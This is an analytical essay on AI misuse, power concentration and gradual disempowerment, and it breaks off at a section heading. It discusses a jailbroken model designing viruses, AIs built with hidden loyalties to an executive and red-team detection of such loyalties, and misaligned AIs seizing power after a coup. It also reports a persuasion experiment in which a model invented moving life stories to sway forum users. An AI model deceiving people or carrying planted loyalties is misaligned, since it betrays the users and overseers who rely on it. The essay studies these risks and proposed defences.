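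Noah Smith thinks a beginner could create a deadly virus without doing any laboratory work. In Noahpinion's *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, he imagines an angry 16-year-old in 2029 who finds a jailbroken Chinese model, somewhat less capable than the best models of the time. The boy asks it for a virus that would destroy humanity. The model designs 100 viruses that cause no symptoms for a long time after infection, and finds an unlicensed laboratory that will make them and post them to him. He sprays them around a shopping centre. Five of the 100 work as intended. Researchers design vaccines overnight, but most people are already infected.

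The randomized trial doesn't test this scenario, because Smith's teenager does no lab work himself. He needs a model that can design several working viruses without testing them, and a laboratory willing to make them for a stranger. The design step may well be a reason to think the story far-fetched, since nobody has shown that a model can predict from a sequence alone how a new virus will spread and kill. Smith says he has not heard even a halfway convincing reason. The laboratory is the other weak point in the plan, and governments can do something about it now.

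### The evidence on cyberattacks

Developers give stronger warnings about cyberattacks. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a "High" cyber risk at launch. It called this a precaution. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level up. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities.

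These levels describe what a skilled user could do with a model, not how much damage people will do with it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, took the Hugging Face attack as a guide to the near future and expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". A cyberattack can ruin a company or close a hospital, and some patients may die. To threaten civilization, it would have to disable many essential systems at once and keep them from recovering, or set off something worse, such as a war.

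Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes one such scenario, in which state-backed hackers release a virus against an enemy's banks. The virus spreads through AI systems worldwide that share the same weaknesses. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services, and recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild the systems. Martin rates this general kind of breakdown as fairly likely but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe.

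### Defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan return to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Much of their confidence about AI's economic effects comes from how slowly organizations adopt new tools. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how much society invests in resilience, its capacity to absorb harm and recover.

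Their strongest example is computer security. The early internet brought self-spreading programs called worms, and teenagers could take down major shopping sites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, issuing patches faster and paying people to report weaknesses. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

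Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a while. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. But they think keeping dangerous abilities away from the public gains little time, because open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, OpenAI's limits on Astra give defenders a few months, and how much the limits help depends on whether defenders use that time to repair the most important systems.

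For biology, they point out that an attacker who has a model's advice still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and apply practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to get round the controls. These measures would also work against a terrorist who had never used AI. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

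The comparison with computers is less comforting here, because a company can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but people killed by a virus can't be brought back. A defence that catches up after six months may be far too late. In Smith's scenario, the vaccines are excellent but arrive after most people have caught the disease. If attackers again have the upper hand for a while, as they did on the early internet, millions of people could die.

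Resilience also has to be built before it can reduce the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this underwhelming, and they blame years of accumulating procedures that have made it hard for many agencies to act together. They use this to explain why people turn instead to drastic measures, such as restricting which models companies may release. The same record is a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready. Someone could agree with all their recommendations and still think the risk is high because they expect governments not to carry them out.

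Their first essay excludes military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis of its own, so it leaves much of Turner's worry about states unanswered. Martin considers war the most serious route to catastrophe that doesn't involve an AI takeover, because new technology has often done its worst damage in wars. He rates it high in severity and moderate in plausibility. His category is broader than misuse, since it includes automated systems that misread a situation and escalate a conflict nobody wanted. He says his ratings are first impressions rather than the product of rigorous analysis.

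### Whether misuse is the main risk

Many people who doubt that AI will turn on humanity say that misuse is the real danger. Whether they are right depends heavily on what they mean by a catastrophe. Casper and his colleagues count an attack as a major incident if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that AI-enabled terrorism will cause a major incident and still think there is almost no chance of it causing extinction.

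Few misuse scenarios end in extinction. Even in Smith's, about a tenth of humanity survives, some 800 million people, though he imagines them living as people did in the Stone Age. In the Noahpinion essay, he puts the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism ends civilization at roughly 10%, and the chance that it causes "truly world-changing" destruction at about 30%. By those estimates, even world-changing destruction would probably not end civilization, and the end of civilization would still be far short of extinction.

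Two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental alarmism make this distinction central to a November 2026 essay for the Breakthrough Journal. They are sceptical of p(doom) and see little evidence that AI agents act from motives of their own. But they accept that governments, criminals and others can use AI to do terrible damage, and they complain that talk of extinction has distracted from this.

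They criticize a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or even billions might die. It couldn't rule out extinction from overheating the climate, because an AI might secretly make huge amounts of very powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear holocaust with survivors would be unthinkable too.

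They are surely right that billions of deaths would matter enormously, but the question of extinction still needs a separate answer for readers who want to know whether humanity could recover. Their objection to the idea of misalignment is weaker. They call the idea incoherent because people describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an order not to hack a website. Calling the first case misuse and the second misalignment removes most of the confusion.

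They also apply their scepticism unevenly. They note that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. But there has been no AI-enabled biological attack either, as Transformer points out, and the two writers don't take that as a reason to dismiss misuse. They say they have no special knowledge of AI. Much of their case comes from experience with earlier technologies whose critics predicted disaster, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

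Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful reason for treating the two risks differently. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already fixed, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is similar, because research may show that the true risk is zero. The risk of nuclear war is different, since it depends on choices people have not yet made. Misuse seems to belong with nuclear war, because research can make an attack harder but can't establish that nobody will ever want to try one.

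This argument is about what kind of uncertainty we face and doesn't show which risk is larger. The two men decline to give numbers for either. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reprint of an earlier essay, they argue that no such estimate rests on a validated method, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. That may be true for misuse as a whole, but researchers can measure some of its steps, as they did in the trial with beginners.

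People who give numbers disagree about the ranking. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* splits a 12% risk of existential catastrophe evenly, with 6% for loss of control and 6% for everything else, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. The even split assumes that a catastrophe of the second kind is about as likely to be existential as a loss of control. That assumption is generous if most such disasters leave hundreds of millions of survivors.

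In a 2019 survey that Martin uses, researchers divided the probability among five AI risk scenarios and an "other" category. The median responses put around 40% on war, misuse and "other" together and 20% on "other" alone, which leaves only about 20% for war and deliberate misuse combined. The respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7, so the survey is weak evidence.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms of various sizes, including mass death short of extinction. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, counting both misuse and misaligned AI. The project also forecasts much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can check those forecasts and may learn something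 about the larger risks.

### The pessimists' reply

Pessimists usually accept that misuse is dangerous but deny that it should be the top priority. One online commenter argued that misuse threatens extinction only once AIs are very powerful, and by then AIs acting for themselves are a threat too. On this view, misuse becomes important if alignment turns out to be very easy, but preventing it won't save anyone if alignment is hard.

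The person they were answering had argued that the two dangers add up, so the technology could kill ordinary people whether or not it works as its makers intend. That person had not claimed that misuse was the larger risk. Seth Herd agreed with Byrnes that easy alignment wouldn't be enough, and expected somebody with access to powerful AI to misuse it or make a serious mistake fairly soon.

The pessimists' reply can be turned into a rough test. Take a reader who thinks misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if alignment is hard, and almost none if it is easy. She gives misuse a 3% chance either way. The two risks are equal when she puts the chance that alignment is hard at 6%:

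0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03

With these invented numbers, she should rank misuse first only if she is more than 94% confident that alignment is easy. If she then decides that nine in ten misuse catastrophes would leave enough survivors to rebuild, her estimate of the misuse risk falls to 0.3%, and the confidence she needs rises to more than 99.4%.

Belrose and Pope may well be that confident, given their 1% estimate. Someone who rejects the counting argument but is unsure whether alignment is easy probably isn't, and shouldn't assume that misuse is the main existential risk. Misuse matters more if she cares about mass death as well as extinction, because an obedient model could help start a pandemic that killed a hundred million people well before any AI was powerful enough to take over the world.

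Narayanan and Kapoor note that stronger computer security and better-protected infrastructure, which guard against misuse, would also hinder a misaligned AI. Keeping the most capable models in a few hands, however, makes them harder for terrorists to obtain but gives those few people a great deal of power. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse first among the ways AI could go badly, yet its author is also particularly worried about safety measures that reserve advanced AI for a "blessed few". He would limit restrictions to specific, measurable risks.

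## Lasting concentration of power

Pope expects people to keep control of AI, but he worries about which people will control it. In a 2023 essay for an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI development, he argued that AI will by default give governments, large companies and the very rich far more power over everyone else. He has set out this worry more fully than any other optimist covered here.

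He starts from the claim that AIs are easier to control than people, which he and Belrose defended together later that year. Here he adds an economic reason. Spending $50 million to make one person perfectly obedient wouldn't be worth it, but spending the same amount on an AI would be well worth it, because the owner could copy the obedient AI as often as she liked.

Rich organizations also have an advantage in building powerful AI. Models improve as developers make them larger, train them for longer and give them more computing power to run on, all of which costs money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and changed its structure to raise enough money. Pope expects relatively few large organizations to keep building the best systems.

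A government or company will then be able to turn money directly into extremely loyal intelligence. Today a president can hire thousands of clever officials, but they aren't much cleverer than the people they govern, and they may refuse an order, leak it or resign. Pope thinks our societies and values depend on rich and poor people having roughly similar intelligence, and on large numbers of people being hard to control from the centre. AI weakens both conditions. Societies could become more centralized than any before, and past some point they probably wouldn't recover.

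Pope gives the least support for this last step. Past dictatorships have ended when the army changed sides, the economy failed, a foreign power invaded or the ruler died without a strong successor. A loyal AI army wouldn't change sides, and AI workers might keep the economy going through a general strike. It is less clear how AI would protect a ruler from a foreign rival that also had AI, or settle who should succeed him.

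### Surveillance, manipulation and cheap intelligence

Pope's example for unfree countries is a government that has a model read everybody's messages and decide whom to imprison. He thought GPT-4 was already good enough for this. Models are cheap enough to run that they could process most electronic communication, and a large share of speech too, because so many people carry smartphones. The main difficulty would be building a system to collect all the messages.

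His example for free countries is more speculative. An attacker trains a model to imitate how a particular person learns and changes her mind. The attacker then searches for a sequence of inputs that changes the model's beliefs and values in the way he wants, and arranges for the real person to have the same experiences. Pope notes that attacks on ChatGPT also started on weaker stand-in models. But he admits that those attacks targeted a model that had stopped learning, while a person keeps learning, and he cites no evidence that the method would work on a human brain. His argument doesn't depend on this example, since mass surveillance would be bad enough.

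Pope also describes a force that works against centralization, an idea he credits to Noah Smith. Training a model costs far more than running it. Once an AI has learned a skill, its owner can offer that skill to millions of people for very little, so a rich employer gains less from having hired most of the experts. Pope thinks this could slow centralization more than almost anything else.

However, a low running cost helps other people only if owners let them use their best models. OpenAI already limits what the public can do with GPT-6 Astra, though it may have good reasons. Even with access, a citizen who can afford one copy of a model is not as powerful as a government that can afford ten million.

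### How a small group could take over

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a government. Davidson, who works at the research organization Forethought, considers a takeover by AI itself the more important risk, so this section includes him for comparison.

Davidson gives more detail in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. A coup normally needs a fair number of soldiers to take part and senior officers who won't oppose it. As long as AI only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs, a leader still depends on them. Davidson expects a sharp change when AI can replace them completely, because the leader then no longer needs anybody's consent. Even a general strike would be much less effective if machines could do the work.

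In the simplest scenario, a president openly announces that the new robot army will obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and dismisses the officers who object. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the American constitution, but he isn't sure it would be illegal, because lawmakers did not have robot armies in mind when they wrote the law.

A company's chief executive could secretly concentrate power in his own hands. Suppose his AIs have taken over the company's research, and he fears that the government will seize them or use them for something terrible. He has the next generation built with a hidden loyalty to him, perhaps telling himself that it is a safeguard. Those AIs design later ones with the same loyalty, and some of them end up running weapons and communications for the army.

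A group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. Davidson thinks this could happen quickly if AI automates AI research, since a company that now depends on perhaps a thousand top researchers might have the equivalent of millions. The company could then use their discoveries in strategy, hacking or weapons design before other people knew what was possible.

In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says arms manufacturers don't use their weapons to overthrow governments because somebody else's soldiers have to operate the weapons and several competing companies would have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if weapons operate themselves and one company's models design most of them. He adds that plotters might need the loyalty of only a tenth of the military AIs, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional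 crisis. If so, training AIs to stand aside whenever the law is unclear would be a poor safeguard.

The evidence about AI's present abilities is patchy. Davidson was surprised by how persuasive AI had become, and recalled a Reddit experiment in which a model researched the people it was arguing with and invented moving stories about its own life. From memory, he put its score near the top percentile of human commenters, but his interviewer didn't expect the study to be published because it broke the forum's rules. Davidson expects skill at political strategy to take longer than skill at coding, because training gives much less direct feedback on it, though a president with an obedient army wouldn't need a brilliant strategy.

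Davidson guesses the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years is about 10%. Ignoring AI, he would put the risk of a coup at perhaps 2%, based on existing political trends. He gave no number for the next five years, and said he sees a risk over that period only because automated research might make AI improve extremely fast.

He also ranks coups above terrorism with AI-designed diseases, though he says he hasn't thought about the comparison in depth. Very few people want everyone to die, while many want more power, and some of those will already control the best AI. Almost everyone in power also has an interest in defences against a pandemic. He also finds it easier to see how a coup could have permanent effects.

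### Safeguards and who would adopt them

Davidson wants AIs in government and the army to obey the law, not any individual, and to report suspicious orders to several people who don't answer to the same boss. He also wants developers to look for hidden loyalties before releasing a model. One team would try to plant a loyalty, and another would try to find it by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and searching the training data. He thinks an outside body should then certify the result, but in mid-2025 he knew of none working on this.

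To prevent one group from getting too far ahead, developers could share their best strategic tools with rival political parties and different branches of government. A legislature or court could also require reports on who is using AI to design weapons. Davidson thinks that if these measures work, democracies could become much harder to overthrow than they are today.

But many of these measures require cooperation from the people they are meant to restrain. Davidson says that American AI companies face hardly any constraints and that the president faces weak ones, which is a large part of why his estimate is as high as 10%. He still has some grounds for hope, because no small group has complete control yet and everyone outside a plot, including rival companies and most of the government, has a reason to stop it.

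### Easy control cuts both ways

Pope's premise that developers can reliably give an AI any aim makes him optimistic about rogue AI but worried about concentration of power, because a developer could make an AI aim to obey him. In the discussion under his essay, Pope agreed that AIs will be better than people at controlling other AIs, and he called this another factor that promotes centralization. *AI is easy to control* uses much the same idea as a reason to expect each generation of AIs to keep the next one safe. A reader persuaded by that argument should lower her estimate of the risk from rogue AI, but should probably raise her estimate of the risk of tyranny.

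Davidson thinks the second effect is smaller than it looks. A president will give AIs control of the army if he believes they are loyal, even if he is wrong. If they are secretly misaligned, he seizes power and then loses it to them. Better alignment would change who rules in the end but have little effect on the chance of a coup. Davidson makes an exception for a world where everybody knows that alignment is unsolved. No sensible ruler would then trust AIs with his army, so solving alignment would make coups more likely.

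A commenter on the coup report argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with a great deal and can't easily have other people monitor it. A human coup might therefore give a misaligned AI the chance it needs to take power, so pessimists about alignment have reason to worry about coups as well.

Davidson's safeguards also depend on controllable AI. A developer who can train an AI to obey a president can presumably train one to obey a constitution. The effect of easy control on the risk of tyranny therefore depends on who chooses the AI's aims and who can check them. Pope's argument from cost suggests that a few rich organizations will choose these aims unless somebody makes them share the decision.

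### Belrose's bet on defence

Belrose's weak expectation that defence will beat attack depends mainly on power becoming more centralized. In the comments on Byrnes's post, she called the evidence mixed and didn't explain how centralization would help. Presumably, a few strong organizations with the best AI could detect and stop everyone else's attacks.

If she is right, part of the fall in one risk comes from a rise in another. Suppose that 100 organizations have powerful AI and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, either by attacking others or by letting an AI go rogue. The total risk is

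1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

Now suppose that only three organizations have powerful AI. The same risk falls to 0.3%. But with 100 organizations, the others could stop any one that tried to rule them, and with three that may no longer be true. If each of the three has a 3% chance of seizing lasting control of society, the total is

1 − 0.999^3 × 0.97^3 = 9.0%

In that case, centralization achieves almost nothing. If the chance for each is 1%, the total is 3.3%, and centralization is very worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show that Belrose's point about defence implies a lower overall risk only if the defenders are fairly trustworthy or somebody can restrain them.

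Earlier in 2023, Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that the global government needed to enforce a ban on AI development would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she called an existential catastrophe in itself. She can consistently expect centralization and fear it. But an authority that could stop every dangerous use of AI would need much of the same power as one that could stop AI development, so her fear should apply to both.

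Centralization may not even provide the protection she expects. *The alignment trap* argues that people bent on seizing control have an advantage over rivals with similar abilities, because they can concentrate on one weak point and need to succeed only once, while defenders have other needs and must succeed everywhere. This argument is too general to settle much, since attackers have always had that advantage and defenders often win. Another writer notes that computing became millions of times cheaper after the 1970s, and sees little sign that even technological revolutions have shifted the balance between attack and defence much.

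The dilemma is sharpest if AI makes possible a weapon that nobody can defend against. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* imagines a coalition of the United States and China that takes over the whole AI supply chain to stop anyone else from building such a weapon. This would keep the world reasonably safe, but everyone else would live at the mercy of two governments. The essay finds no reasonable alternative. One reply accepted that some concentration would be necessary and asked how to widen political control over the small number of AIs that remain. This seems a better question, because many people can share control of a single system. Davidson likewise thinks that rule by ten people would be considerably less bad than rule by one, though still very bad.

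Another reader of Byrnes's post asked about power-hungry people, and doubted that the first company with an obedient superhuman AI would give up its position. The member of the optimists' Discord server whose estimate rose to 20% replied that they felt somewhat out of their depth. They took some hope from Paretotopian goal alignment, the idea that AI could make everyone so much richer that sharing the gains would be better than fighting over them. That prospect should appeal much less to people who want to rule than to people who want wealth.

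### The case for open models

Many people see open models as the obvious remedy, because no company can cut off access to them. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that relying only on closed corporate systems would centralize control and could distribute the benefits unequally. Open models also make it harder for an owner to undercut Smith's point about low running costs.

A reader asked Pope whether he would go as far as open-sourcing AI, given that terrorists and dictators would get access too. Pope answered that he wasn't recommending complete decentralization. He thinks today's world is close to the decentralized end of the range he has in mind, and he fears a big, fast move towards centralization.

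Others have sought a middle position. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but thinks that safety has become a reason to let a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI. He rejects unconditional openness and proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, also call the choice between a few powerful laboratories and unchecked open models a false one.

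Governments may not be able to get rid of open models. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* points out that most of the developers releasing highly capable ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, are beyond the American government's reach. The continued availability of open models makes a complete monopoly on AI less likely. It does less to prevent a coup, because open models spread knowledge and skill but not data centres or weapons, and a president's control of the army doesn't depend on which models other people have.

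### Pauses and regulation

Pope thinks regulation could either centralize power or spread it, depending on its form. He thinks a pause that affected all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce centralization, because others could catch up. A pause that affected only half of them would probably help the other half pull further ahead. He tentatively guesses that slowing progress in computer hardware would reduce centralization, since large organizations gain most from more hardware. Regulation might also spread power on average if countries that are behind in AI adopt looser rules. He notes that China is an exception, because it is authoritarian and already close to the front.

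Pope is most worried about a government panel that has to approve every new use of AI and can reject any use as inappropriate. Whoever controlled the panel could block any project they disliked, so political factions would fight to control it. The panel would also have a strong interest in people never agreeing that alignment was solved. He would allow such a body to consider only specific, narrowly defined safety problems, measured as objectively as possible.

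He also proposes laws against AI-powered mass censorship and against large, lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to elites and security services. He suggests a "right to refuse simulation" to protect people from the personalized manipulation he describes. Asked how this would work, he said it would be fine to imitate someone's writing style, but not to collect biometric data on them and build a model of them to find out what would make them like Pepsi.

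Belrose is more opposed to pauses than Pope is. She expects chips to keep improving during a pause while research on models stands still, so after ten years the same money would buy at least 16 times as much computing power. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve very suddenly, and one or a few systems might gain immense power. The laggards Pope describes might catch up during the pause, but someone could still leap ahead when it ended.

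She refers readers to Barnett (2023), *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, for the danger of tyranny. Barnett says that governments and scientists tend either to lift a moratorium quickly, as scientists did with their 1974 halt to some genetic engineering, or to turn it into an indefinite ban. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI is somewhat plausible and would probably do more harm than good. It would also need a permanent enforcer, whereas a six-month pause might rely on temporary inspectors.

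### Why totals leave this out

People often use p(doom) to mean the probability of extinction, which excludes a dictatorship whose subjects survive. Other estimates count only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, which excludes an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant. The forecasting study Robins first relied on defined catastrophe so narrowly that it would also have missed most tyrannies. Lasting tyranny is also harder to define than extinction, because it is hard to say when a tyranny counts as permanent.

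Permanent global tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Belrose's standard. But the 1% estimate she and Pope give excludes misuse, so it probably doesn't cover a tyranny that people create on purpose.

Davidson's figure can't simply fill the gap, because an American coup might be brief or leave the rest of the world free. AI accounts for about 8 points of his 10%. If a quarter of those coups led to a permanent and drastic loss for humanity, they would add a risk of 2%. Combined with Belrose and Pope's 1%, that gives

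1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 3.0%

If only one in 20 did, the total would be 1.4%. The fractions are guesses, and the total leaves out coups in other countries and rulers who already have absolute power. Even so, a reader who accepts the 1% could reasonably conclude that most of the remaining risk comes from people who succeed in controlling AI.

Some people already give this kind of outcome more weight than an AI takeover. One commenter puts the chance of extreme concentration of power, loss of democracy or gradual disempowerment at around 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI once developers have taken precautions. The 40% covers both rulers deliberately seizing power and institutions slowly ceasing to need people, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

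## Gradual loss of control through competition

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner lists competitive pressure to automate economic decisions among his worries but doesn't develop the point. One commenter on the memo had worried for years about a similar scenario, in which AI companies follow every law and market rule, and change the rules through legal lobbying, yet most people end up without the resources to survive. This could happen without a coup or an AI escaping human control.

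*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably only because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines can do all these jobs better and more cheaply, an institution's growth no longer depends on people or their welfare. The paper counts this as an existential risk because humans' loss of influence would be global and permanent. That loss could even end in extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

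David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, applied the argument to democracy in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

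Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of Duvenaud's account, because their governments can manage without taxing most people. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say in government, as the account would predict. But these monarchies also provide generous benefits, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, is still one. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may therefore still treat them well, especially if it already has good institutions. This is only limited reassurance about AI, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries.

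### A firm that has to automate

Suppose a woman owns a freight company that takes in $100 million a year and spends $95 million, including $40 million on the people who set prices, buy fuel and decide which contracts to accept. Her rivals start using AI to do this work for $10 million a year and cut their prices by a tenth. If she keeps her staff and matches the new price, her revenue falls to $90 million and she loses $5 million a year. If she automates as well, her costs fall to $65 million and she makes $25 million a year. The company can't survive many years of losses, even if she would like to keep her staff.

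Prices will probably keep falling once every firm has automated. When the freight company owner's revenue has fallen to $70 million, she makes the same $5 million profit as before. This hypothetical example shows how every owner can automate and end up no richer. Customers gain a lot because freight costs 30% less, but no owner can afford to rehire the old staff unless her rivals do the same.

She might keep a few managers to approve the AI's decisions. If approval takes a day and her rivals answer customers within a minute, she loses business. If the managers hardly ever overrule the AI, paying them also looks like a waste of money. She might stop requiring approval for small contracts first and for large ones a few years later. She could easily reverse any of these steps at the time, but after ten years the company may have nobody who knows how to price a contract.

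Kulveit and his colleagues expect it to become harder over time for people to protect their place in the economy through politics, because companies that profit from automation can spend their wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in ways that make them richer still. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. AI may also give that government more influence over what people read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organize against it.

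### How much people have handed over so far

More companies are using AI, but the evidence that it gives them an advantage is still thin. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

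If automation doesn't yet raise profits at most companies, the freight owner's rivals can't undercut her by much, and she can still afford to keep her staff. But managers may automate before they see any benefit because they fear falling behind. These surveys also measure how many firms use AI, which is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. A company that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts as a user even if people still decide everything important.

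AI laboratories seem to have delegated much more. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that, by the company's own measurements, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention.

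Both companies sell the systems they are measuring, and "led" could mean many things. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter within six months, in a highly competitive industry, is roughly what Kulveit's account would predict. The laboratories have not handed over everything, since OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. It would also help to measure how often people reject what the AI proposes, and whether they could still do the work without it.

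### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will act on AIs. This differs from the evolution analogy, which compares AI training to evolution. In Pope's summary, Hendrycks argues that selection will favour AIs that gather resources and copy themselves as widely as possible, until these AIs use up what people need to survive.

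Pope thinks this greatly overestimates selection. He describes it as making many slightly different copies of a model, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. Gradient descent is far more powerful because it calculates how to change every parameter at once. In a network with a billion parameters, a small random change is almost entirely in directions that don't improve the model. A developer who tries 1,000 such changes and keeps the best will typically improve the model about one ten-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size would.

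Selection could also act on a network's design, training objective or data. Pope agrees but thinks most design choices have little effect on a model's values. Someone could choose data that encourages a model to copy itself, but people can inspect the data, trace harmful behaviour to particular examples and decide what to include. He thinks evolutionary incentives are as poor a guide to AI's future as the breeze is to an aircraft carrier's course.

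Pope's reply is a good answer to the fear that AIs will drift towards selfishness through random variation, but it does much less to answer Turner's worry about competition. Even if gradient descent works as well as Pope thinks and the freight owner's AI does exactly what she asks, competition affects what she asks it to do. Developers control the training data, but they have to sell the result, and customers under pressure will prefer the AI that makes them the most money. Hendrycks gives competition between companies and between armies a large role in his argument, so Pope's reply answers only part of it.

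Selection among firms can also be slow. If firms run by AI have 5% of a market and grow by 10% a year while the others grow by 5%, the AI-run firms will take about 63 years to reach half the market. The change could take only a few years if owners anticipate it and copy their rivals. The speed therefore depends mostly on people's decisions, which laws and public opinion can influence.

### Whether honest AIs would help people coordinate

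The main objection to Kulveit's argument is that people with well-behaved AIs would see the danger and act. One commenter on the paper thought many of its feedback loops would be less likely if AIs don't lie or tamper egregiously, AIs don't get strong rights before developers have fully aligned them, and there is no major global war. Owners would then understand what their AIs were doing and could stop them. Politicians could change a system that had obviously bad consequences, and people could still choose what to read and watch. The commenter accepted that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

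On this view, the freight owner could ask her AI what would happen if every firm automated, and it would answer honestly. It could also help her draft a law or find allies.

Another commenter replied that people often know about a danger and still can't stop it. AI developers continue despite serious worries about the technology because they expect others to build it if they don't. The commenter also cited climate change, where detailed scientific reports have not led to enough action. The freight owner has the same problem. Her AI can correctly tell her that all the firms would be better off under an agreement and that she will go bankrupt if she acts alone.

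The first commenter wondered how the world could be so prosperous if coordination were that hard, and thought the climate reports were less gloomy than the reply suggested. History partly supports the commenter's doubt about coordination being so hard. Nineteenth-century mill owners had a strong incentive to employ children because their competitors did, and British law reduced that incentive by restricting child labour in every mill. Honest AIs could make such laws easier to design and enforce. But a national law doesn't bind foreign competitors, and a government may hesitate to limit automation if it fears a rival's army or economy will overtake its own.

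*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is much more pessimistic. It treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align AIs with their users, because people will voluntarily give AIs more and more power. It considers humans unlikely to survive for long after that. Competition gives people a reason to hand over power, but they would die as a result only if AIs, or the institutions that use them, also took the resources people need.

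Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. According to a reply defending the paper, the convincing versions of its argument don't require misaligned AI if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of. The claim doesn't extend to an AI that reliably acts on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Belrose and Pope's case for easy control mostly supports alignment in the first sense, so a reader could accept it and still worry about competition.

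*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* discusses a version of the scenario in which AIs are moderately misaligned but don't seek power. It treats this version as distinct and worth some consideration, and finds it perhaps plausible but not convincing. This seems reasonable, because a modest fault in every AI's advice could make people slower to notice that they were losing control.

### Whether people would resist

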